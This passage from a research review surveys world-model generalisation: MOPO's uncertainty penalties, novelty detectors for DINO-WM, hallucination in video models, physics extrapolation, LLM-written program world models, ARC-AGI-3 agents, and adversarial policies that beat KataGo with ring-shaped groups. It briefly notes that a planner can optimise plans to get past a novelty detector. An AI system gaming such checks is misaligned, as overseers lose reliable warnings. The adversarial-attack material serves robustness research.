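Yu and colleagues built two tests that required better behaviour than the data contained. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from a two-legged simulated robot learning to run, and the new task is to run while jumping as high as possible. In ant-angle, the data come from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task is to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The researchers recalculated the rewards in the data to match each new task.

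The table gives average returns. BEAR and the two versions of BRAC are model-free methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

| | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|
| Best run in the data | 1,808.6 | 2,311.9 |
| MOPO | 4,016.6 | 2,530.9 |
| MBPO (no penalty) | 2,971.4 | 13.6 |
| SAC | −3,588.2 | −966.4 |
| BEAR | 16.8 | 1,658.2 |
| BRAC-p | 1,069.9 | 1,806.7 |
| BRAC-v | 871 | 2,333 |

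On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO scored more than twice as high as the best recorded run. The ant-angle result is less impressive than Yu and colleagues suggest, because MOPO beat the best recorded run by only about 9%, and BRAC-v, which uses no model, also slightly beat that run.

When Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from MOPO, the average return fell sharply on both tasks, to 18.6 on ant-angle and −980.8 on halfcheetah-jump, where the standard deviation across runs was 5,625. On a standard running task with the same two-legged robot, the average return was almost the same without the penalty (6,409) as with it (6,406).

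They also tried larger angles. At 45 degrees, MOPO scored 2,571, below the best recorded run (3,169). At 60 degrees it scored 841, against 1,954 for the best run, and at 90 degrees it scored −503, against 839. The reward formula helps to explain this pattern because it rewards speed in the new direction. A robot that kept running straight ahead would still get 87% of its old speed reward at 30 degrees, but only 50% at 60 degrees and nothing at 90. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO can't generalise to tasks that require states completely outside the data.

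### Too cautious, or confidently wrong

These failures support a common objection to uncertainty penalties, that they achieve safety by keeping the agent near its data. Yu and colleagues reply that MOPO penalises estimated error, not unfamiliarity, so the agent can leave the data wherever the model still predicts well. This depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy.

The corridor example shows how a penalty can rule out the correct action. Suppose an ensemble contains the correct model and the conveyor-belt model, both of which fit the demonstrations. From cell 4, both predict that a right step leads to cell 5. For a left step, the correct model predicts cell 3 and the conveyor-belt model predicts cell 5. With the goal at cell 2, the average predicted utility is −2 for stepping left and −3 for stepping right. But the models disagree by two cells about the left step, so its penalised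 score is −2 − 2λ. If λ is above 0.5, the planner steps right, away from the goal.

The opposite danger is that networks with the same design and training data may extend those data in the same wrong way, and their agreement then makes an error look safe. If both models were conveyor belts, for example, they would agree perfectly and the penalty would be zero, although both would be wrong about the left step.

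On halfcheetah-jump, the estimate seems to have been good enough. Using the model's true error, taken from the simulator, as the penalty gave a return of 3,819, slightly below MOPO's. A penalty based on disagreement between the networks gave 3,577. Yu and colleagues couldn't run the true-error test on ant-angle, so it is unclear whether excessive caution or undetected errors caused the failures at larger angles.

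### A novelty detector for DINO-WM

Another approach is to measure unfamiliarity directly. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a detector to DINO-WM, the image-based world model that also took part in the AnyGoal tests. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It trains on the same images as the world model, after DINO-WM's vision network has encoded them, so it should rebuild familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner minimises

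total cost = distance from the goal + w × (sum of rebuilding errors along the plan)

Jing and Boularias deliberately used small datasets of random actions, and tested the planner on five scenes per task. The scores measure how far the final arrangement was from the goal, so lower is better:

| Task | DINO-WM | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing small particles | 0.391 | 0.362 |
| Pushing a rope | 1.394 | 1.014 |
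| Moving a cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 |

These figures use the best weight w for each task, which makes the method look better. With w = 0.125, the best value for the rope, the particle score was 0.422, worse than with no detector. The cloth score rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, which is unsurprising with only five scenes.

Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the detector biases the planner against unseen states. The detector can also miss wrong predictions, because it examines the predicted state without checking whether the action would lead there. For example, the conveyor-belt model predicts that a left step from cell 4 leads to cell 5. Cell 5 appears in every demonstration, so a detector would not flag the prediction.

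A planner can also search for plans that get past a detector. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* points out that novelty scores are based on a predicted trajectory, which the planner has already optimised to look successful whether or not the plan would work. The paper proposes checking a plan against its own prediction, which doesn't require retraining the world model.

### Using uncertainty to choose new data

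Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, study the same weakness in video models. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and kept another ten for testing. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the scene before predicting anything. For example, it may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from training.
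- In action-marginalised hallucination, the model largely ignores the action, which is the shortcut that Nam and colleagues described.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, an imagined sequence goes wrong in an implausible way, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signs, none of which needs labels or extra training. The first turns a predicted state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of generating it. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. They divide each measure by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises all three.

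Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of the predicted video, on about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks. The measures also detected tasks with hallucinations, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the amount of motion alone scored 0.927. Hansen and Wang count a scene as diverging if the prediction is no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing by motion may therefore explain part of the measures' success. Motion alone was worse at detecting ignored actions (0.803).

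MOPO subtracts uncertainty from the reward because it can't collect more data, whereas Hansen and Wang use uncertainty as a reward because they can. Their planner looks for actions whose predicted results score high on the first warning sign, carries them out, and adds the actual results to the training data. They compared this "curiosity" method with other ways of collecting 50 runs on each task. The table gives results on the ten new tasks, with video quality in decibels relative to repeating the last frame and the planning score on a scale from 0 to 1.

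| Source of extra data | Video quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Data collected through curiosity, without an expert, led to about 90% of the score achieved with expert data. Random actions made the video much more accurate but the plans worse, so accurate video again did not guarantee good planning. Each planning score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

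Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their results support this, but preventing hallucination on new tasks required experience of those tasks. Sampling the old data more evenly across tasks improved predictions on familiar tasks but made almost no difference to video quality on new ones. Perception may not require such experience, since an existing image encoder trained on far more data reproduced the new scenes about as well as the old ones without further training.

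*MEND* (2026) describes another use for a warning, which is to locate the suspicious parts of a predicted scene and then either correct them during planning or save the prediction for later retraining.

### When the observation may be wrong

A planner can also go wrong when a sensor fails. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a world model to filter observations before the agent acts on them. For an agent with several sensors, they measure surprise as the difference between the state the model predicted and the state it infers after seeing the new data. The agent then uses the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise. They also leave out sensors at random during training so that the agent learns to cope without them.

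An agent with one sensor can't switch to another. If its model reconstructs an image unusually badly, with an error five standard deviations from the normal average, the agent tries to remove the noise. If that fails, it ignores the image and relies on the model's prediction until a usable image arrives.

The researchers tested the filters in CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot navigation tasks. They added glare, blocked views and other faults, but in the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always worked. In a four-lane driving task with a single sensor, the filter scored highest for every type of noise shown. They also applied it to Cosmos, a video generator, with 75% of the input corrupted. The average quality score of the videos rose from 0.755 to 0.810, though this score measures only the videos, not decisions based on them.

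This filter handles uncertainty in the opposite way to MOPO, since it relies on the model over the new observation. That makes sense when a camera fails. But surprise can also rise because the world has changed, as when a car drives on ice for the first time. An agent that rejected those observations would keep planning for a dry road.

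## Neural predictors and written programs as models of unfamiliar worlds

Penalties and filters limit the damage from a wrong prediction, but they don't correct the prediction. A car driving on ice for the first time needs a model that is accurate on ice. The same laws of motion apply to fast and slow objects and to rough and slippery roads, so a model that captured those laws could in principle predict motion at speeds and on surfaces absent from its training data. Researchers have tried to build such a model by training a neural network to predict motion, hoping it will learn the laws, or by having a language model write the laws as a computer program.

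### Balls that move faster than any in training

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested the first approach on simulated balls. In each video, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a ball that started out moving sideways fell under gravity. The video generator received the first three frames, which are enough to calculate each ball's speed, and produced the rest. Software then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their speeds with the correct ones.

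The generators had between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters. They were trained from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, so no earlier training could influence the results. The out-of-range tests used balls with sizes or starting speeds that never occurred in training.

Increasing model size and training data reduced error inside the training range. On the constant-speed task, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest generator with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most. The measuring software has an error of 0.010 even on perfect videos, so little room for improvement remained. Outside the training range, the same large generator had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high, and scale made no consistent difference. As the data grew a hundredfold, the medium-sized generator's out-of-range error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A generator with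 456 million parameters did no better.

The rule "new position = old position + speed × time" would have worked at all of these speeds. Further experiments suggest that the generators were instead continuing whichever training video looked most similar. In one experiment, the training balls moved at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 and the test balls at speeds between 1.0 and 2.5. The generated balls tended to speed up towards the training range. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, some slow balls that had been moving right reversed direction after the third frame.

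In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, the generator turned it into a square as soon as the supplied frames ended, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 tests. As in the corridor, the training data didn't determine the answer, because "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square" fit every video equally well. A person would choose the first rule because of a lifetime spent watching other objects, and a network trained from scratch doesn't have that experience.

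The generators did better when the missing cases lay between ones they had seen in training. When trained on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, they shifted intermediate speeds towards one range or the other, but with a narrower gap they predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, errors stayed small when the training data surrounded the missing combination of speeds, but became large when the combination lay outside the training data.

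Increasing scale also made generated videos of new object combinations more plausible. Kang and colleagues built scenes from a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and set ten aside for testing. Human judges found 67% of the test videos physically implausible when the generator had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. A smaller generator trained on 60 combinations produced 24% implausible videos, so model size mattered too. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with its variety, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Success at recombining objects also doesn't carry over to every setting. For example, it didn't extend to the robot world models in AnyGoal when a new goal required contact.

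### Building motion into the network

If a network doesn't find the rule for moving objects, its designers can supply part of it. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor built this way and tested on Kang and colleagues' simulator. The predictor turns each frame into a list of positions and sizes, and calculates velocity and acceleration from the first three frames. The network predicts only how the acceleration will change. Fixed arithmetic then adds the acceleration to the velocity, and the velocity to the position.

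Suppose a falling ball is at heights 100, 95 and 80 in the first three frames. Its velocity is −5 and then −15, so its acceleration is −10. If the network predicts no change in acceleration, the next velocity is −25 and the next height is 55, which is correct. The same steps work for a ball falling from any height at any speed.

The table gives the average error in position over five kinds of motion, including bouncing balls and balls that grow or shrink as if moving towards or away from the camera:

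| Predictor | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard video generator | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| New method without the built-in arithmetic | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| New method without the list of positions and sizes | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Full method | 0.044 | 0.057 |

Li, Liu and colleagues describe their method as the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond its training distribution. However, two of the five kinds of motion, constant speed and free fall, left the network little to learn. Acceleration doesn't change in either, so a network that always output zero would predict them correctly. Collisions are a better test because the network has to predict a sudden change. After a collision, the full method's error was 0.063 inside the training range and 0.104 outside it, whereas for constant speed it barely rose (from 0.044 to 0.046). The method still did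 much better than the standard generator, whose error after a collision rose from 0.070 to 0.333.

The method also draws each new frame by stretching and shifting the last frame it received, which helps preserve an object's colour and shape. This may be why a version trained only on red balls moving right could predict a blue square moving left.

### Lamps of unfamiliar length

The two studies above trained their networks from scratch. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using six video generators that had already been trained on large video collections. Each generator received a small amount of further training on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective included no physics terms.

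A long pendulum swings more slowly than a short one, so the rate of the swing in a generated video implies a pendulum length. The training lamps had lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres (these are the lengths of simple pendulums that would swing at the same rate), and the test lamps had lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Three of the generators, Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, always produced a swing faster than any in the training range for the shorter lamp and slower than any for the longer one. Wan's median error in length was at most 6.3%, whereas copying the nearest training video would have given an error of 14% to 17%.

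Two networks trained from scratch on the same lamp videos had about half of Wan's error on familiar kinds of test, but their swings moved outside the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three lamps, the two networks merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained generators kept the lamps separate.

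These results don't contradict Kang and colleagues, since networks trained from scratch extrapolated poorly in both studies. Pretraining seems to account for the better extrapolation, but it also makes "outside the training range" harder to define, because the pretrained generators had probably seen many swinging objects before they saw a simulated lamp. The test also went only modestly outside the range. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the longest test lamp swung only about 8% more slowly than the longest training lamp.

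Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a finer point of the law. For a swing that starts at angle θ₀ (in radians), the period is approximately

T(θ₀) = T₀ × (1 + θ₀² / 16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. By the exact formula, a pendulum released at 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer per swing than one released at 10 degrees. Five of the six generators reproduced this slowing after seeing two seconds of motion, even though the effect contributed little to the training videos, where most swings were small.

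From a single image, only Wan reproduced the lamp's swing, in three out of four runs. Hunyuan's lamp stayed at 60 degrees. Hunyuan did produce the correct motion when given two seconds of video, so it seems to have learned how a lamp swings but not how to start the swing from an unfamiliar pose. A wrong prediction can therefore come from a misjudged starting state as well as from a wrong model of motion. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video generators contain a readable signal of physical plausibility even when the videos break the laws of physics. A planner that works from the finished video can't use that signal.

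### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A network can also predict motion almost perfectly but fail at a closely related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

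The researchers then gave the network some further training to predict the force on each planet, which follows from Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits, and it predicted the force poorly at the others. They also used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity that the network's predictions implied on a larger set of simulated solar systems. Five samples of these systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

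To check that the task was solvable, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions for all five samples. The researchers had also chosen test points that resembled points with known forces, and the solar systems were of a familiar kind. Only the quantity to predict was new, so the transformer's failure was not caused by inputs outside the range of its data.

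The implied law was still wrong after Vafa and colleagues allowed for the fact that orbits don't reveal everything the force depends on. A planet's path around a much heavier sun is almost the same whatever the planet weighs, so the network had no way to learn the planet's mass from it. The researchers therefore supplied two known forces from each test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does depend on both masses.

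Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn the information their training task requires and lose some of the rest. Networks trained to predict the next move chose legal moves at least 99% of the time. When asked to reconstruct the board, one of them often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. MuZero did something similar in Chaser when it lost track of the player's character.

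*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with gravity to the design of the network. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and it started training without any information that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. Even after 20 billion symbols of training data, the coordinates could be read only roughly from its internal representation, with 86% of the variation explained. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity. In small experiments, dividing the coordinates into more symbols made the representation less accurate. By the paper's fitted formula, doubling the number of symbols requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy.

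They changed three things. The network received coordinates as ordinary numbers, it trained with noise added to the past positions so that it would tolerate its own errors, and it could look back only a short way. The last change matters because of how motion under gravity works. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

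A network given a long stretch of a planet's orbit can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, without using acceleration. According to Liu and colleagues, if the network is given only the last few positions, it has to represent the gravitational force to predict the next one.

This is a weaker assumption than the arithmetic that Li, Liu and colleagues built in, since the network still has to learn the force. But the orbits were also simpler than those in the original study, because the central body always had the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the next. If the mass varies, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, the network needs at least one more position to infer the strength of the pull.

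### A language model writes the rules

A program can state a law directly. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state, like the corridor's "new position = position + step". A person wrote that rule, but in WorldCoder, a system from 2024, a language model writes the program in Python. The process has five steps:

1. The agent acts for a while and records what follows each action.
2. The language model reads some of these records and writes functions that predict the next state and the reward.
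3. Software runs the program on the recorded states and actions, and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. The language model edits the program to correct the errors.
5. A planner uses the program to find actions that lead to a reward. If the agent then observes something the program didn't predict, the new record goes back to step 3.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that once the program exists, predictions take little compute because they require no further calls to the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that such a program gives the same output every time it receives the same input, and that people can inspect and test it separately from the language model. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder can adapt its model to another environment by editing the code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024)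 describes a related method that uses tree search to choose which version of the program to improve next.

These systems worked mainly in text games and simple grid worlds. For anything more complicated, a single program has to account for everything at once, and the number of ways to write it becomes enormous. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore had a language model write hundreds of small programs instead. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. The world model combines them in a weighted product:

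P(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

Each p is the probability that one small program assigns to a possible next state, and each θ is that program's weight.

For example, suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall. The movement rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to a velocity of −2 and 0.1 to a velocity of 0. A rule about walls reverses these probabilities. If the movement rule has a weight of 1 and the wall rule a weight of 2, the products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for staying put. The model therefore assigns a 90% probability to staying put. A rule about skulls would assign both velocities the same probability, so it wouldn't affect the prediction.

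PoE-World learns from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, or less than a minute of play. A language model writes rules from short stretches of the demonstration, and an optimiser weights the rules to make the recorded events as probable as possible. The system deletes rules with very low weights and repeats the process as the agent collects more experience. It can therefore correct a mistake by adding or removing a small rule without rewriting the whole program. It also learns hard constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes.

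### Rearranged Atari games

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key, and in the demonstration the player never reached it. The researchers also built altered versions of both games from familiar kinds of object and gave PoE-World no demonstrations of them. Altered Pong has three balls and three opponents, and altered Montezuma's Revenge has more skulls and ladders and a different map.

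The table gives average scores. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent scores only if it collects the key.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
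| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's scores changed little when the games changed, as one would hope from a set of rules about objects. It still lost heavily at Pong, where PPO did far better after enough practice. The scores of 100 make the planner look more reliable than it was. In a separate count, it succeeded in five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge and four of nine at the altered version.

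The researchers describe these results as generalisation without further training on the altered games, which may be slightly generous because the agents could practise for up to 3,000 steps before evaluation. The altered versions also test only new combinations of familiar elements, with no new kinds of object and no new physics.

Without the hard constraints, the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts at each version of Montezuma's Revenge. The constraints barely changed how often the model predicted the next frame correctly, which was about 30% of the time in the original game and 43% in the altered one. But a planner relies on many predictions in a row, and a single impossible scene, such as the player standing inside a wall, can ruin all the predictions after it.

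WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and sometimes included bullets, which don't exist in the game. The bullets probably came from the language model's knowledge of other games. That knowledge is useful when it suggests that players climb ladders, but it can also add rules that the records don't support.

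### When a short rule holds

The corridor shows why a short rule can extrapolate. A table of results for its ten cells and two possible steps needs 20 entries, and the demonstrations fill in only five. One recorded step in each direction is enough to determine b and c in the rule "new position = position + b × step + c", which then predicts every entry correctly except the two steps that would leave the corridor.

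A large neural network could match the same two records and predict almost anything elsewhere, depending on its design and how it was trained. A decision tree would repeat its outermost value outside the range of the records. The short rule allows fewer predictions, so it extrapolates well if the world follows a rule of that form.

Whether a rule can be short depends on the language it is written in. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that earlier systems used small special-purpose languages and did well on benchmarks designed alongside those languages. Python can express any rule a computer can follow, but a program can refer only to what its input contains. PoE-World describes each object by its type, position, size, velocity and visibility. If a game had patches of ice and the input didn't record them, no program could express the rule that players slip on ice. It could at best predict that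 players sometimes slip, apparently at random.

Faulty observations cause a different problem. If a program is exactly right but the object detector makes a mistake in one frame out of 100, the program will appear to be wrong about ten times in 1,000 frames. A repair process that must match every record will add a special case for each apparent error, making the program longer and less accurate in new situations. PoE-World reduces this risk by using probabilistic rules. But it still relied on a detector that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. PoE-World therefore avoided extracting objects from images, the step where many of the neural world models in this report went wrong.

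Vafa and colleagues' force laws show that a short formula can still be wrong if it is fitted to bad data. The software that produced them found Newton's law when given accurate data, but when given a network's poor predictions, it returned equally short formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), that described nothing in nature.

### Learning a game without instructions

In all these tests, researchers chose what the system would observe and, in most of them, gave it suitable data. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to collect its own data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small grid games without instructions, so an agent has to act to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The benchmark measures how efficiently it does this. In March 2026, its designers knew of no other general agent benchmark on which AI systems still had much room to improve.

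An agent with a high score might work out explicit rules and plan with them, or it might recognise similarities to games it has seen before, and we can't tell which from the score alone. An agent can even do fairly well without general rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that keeps a map of the states it has visited and favours actions on parts of the screen that look important. Before the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out, this program clearly outperformed the leading language models of the time. Its map records the result of each action it tried, but contains no rule for predicting the results of actions it hasn't tried.

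Researchers can test what an agent has learned by asking it about the environment, rather than only counting its wins. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* with AutumnBench, a collection of small interactive worlds followed by separate challenges. They collected results from people, reasoning models and methods that build an explicit world model, and they keep some problems private so that developers can't train on them.

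The most direct evidence of explicit models in ARC-AGI-3 comes from agents whose developers told them to build such models. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes agents instructed to write a program that reduces the screen to a few important values and predicts how each action changes them. After every turn, the agent compares the prediction with the actual screen and corrects the program if they differ. Once the program seems reliable, the agent uses it to search for a plan. This is essentially WorldCoder's process, applied to a game whose goal is also unknown.

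With GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, these agents scored 85.1% on the 25 public games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 13.3% for the same model on those games without the extra software. The developers ran the agents themselves, on games that anyone can study in advance, so the 85.1% may overstate how well the agents would do on unseen games. The agents also had a memory system and other tools, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the written models.

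The agents saved working model code in 22 of the 25 games, about 4,400 lines in total. So current language models can write explicit models of unfamiliar games when told to. It is unclear how often they do so without being told, and how much of their success depends on it.

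## When only the evaluation is learned: Go programs and reward models

In most of the cases so far, a system had to learn how the world responds to its actions, which makes it hard to separate a wrong prediction from a wrong judgement of the result. Go programs and language models don't need a learned world model. A Go program contains the exact rules, so it can compute the board that follows from a move. When a language model adds a word to an answer, the result is the answer with that word added. But both rely on a trained network to judge how good the result is, so if they go wrong in an unfamiliar situation, the fault probably lies in that judgement.

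KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates the chance of winning from a position and assigns a probability to each possible move. Its search combines the two with a rule like MuZero's. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, which correspond to MuZero's simulations.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

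In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started as a network with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game against the strongest KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with early versions. Once the program won often enough, they moved it on to later versions, and then let KataGo search more before each move.

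The first attack this produced won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It worked by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, a few stray enemy stones can stop a player from scoring an area. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

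They repeated the training against the protected KataGo and got a different attack, this time using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule made little difference to this attack, which won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits when KataGo played without it.

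Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits was already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped but did not make KataGo safe. The last two rows differ by only five games. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

The attacking program is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, by exploiting a weakness particular to KataGo.

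### Rings of stones

In the games it lost, KataGo built a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

People can learn the attacker's strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent.

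KataGo's developer suggested an explanation in the online discussion *there are probably no superhuman go ais*. A player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A network could estimate whether a group is safe by passing counts of liberties from each stone to its neighbours. This method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated, correct one. If the group forms a ring, the counts could travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice. The developer was more than 70% confident of the broad explanation that convolutional networks like KataGo's, which build up a picture of the board from small patches, had seen too few examples of rings.

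Rings are legal and don't require an unusual board, so this need not be a failure outside the support of the training data. But the guarantee for a changed distribution is of little use here. If rings decided one self-play game in 10,000 and an attacker created them in every game, the guarantee would only limit the average error to 10,000 times its level in training. KataGo could then have a very low average error in training and still lose nearly every game to the attacker.

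Search can compensate for a wrong evaluation if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, after which the winner is easy to identify. But it may miss that line of play, because KataGo's search spends most of its visits on moves to which its own network assigns a high probability.

### Defences and new attacks

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attack hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further against the improved KataGo. The attacking program used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

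Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own, which by then had gone on for longer and included more positions. Another was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest attack and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attacks against each one:

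| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
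| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit. It plays as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. It makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

The arms race did make KataGo harder to beat. With enough search, it usually beat every attacker it had trained against, and the newly trained attacker almost never won at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. But the last attacker in the arms race still won 42% of games at that level, after using only about a quarter of the computing power that had gone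 into KataGo. The attackers' rings differed in size, in position and in the stones inside them. A person would find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one kind often failed against the next.

The vision transformer's result counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the problem, but it is compatible with the other half of the developer's explanation, that self-play produces too few rings. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself has little reason to explore strategies that neither would use. They leave open whether another architecture could solve the problem. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and its developers report a far lower attack success rate than the 70.44% they measured before the change. Tseng and colleagues describe that design as more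 robust but still vulnerable.

In all these tests, defending against a known attack took little computing power. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against enough attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing power.

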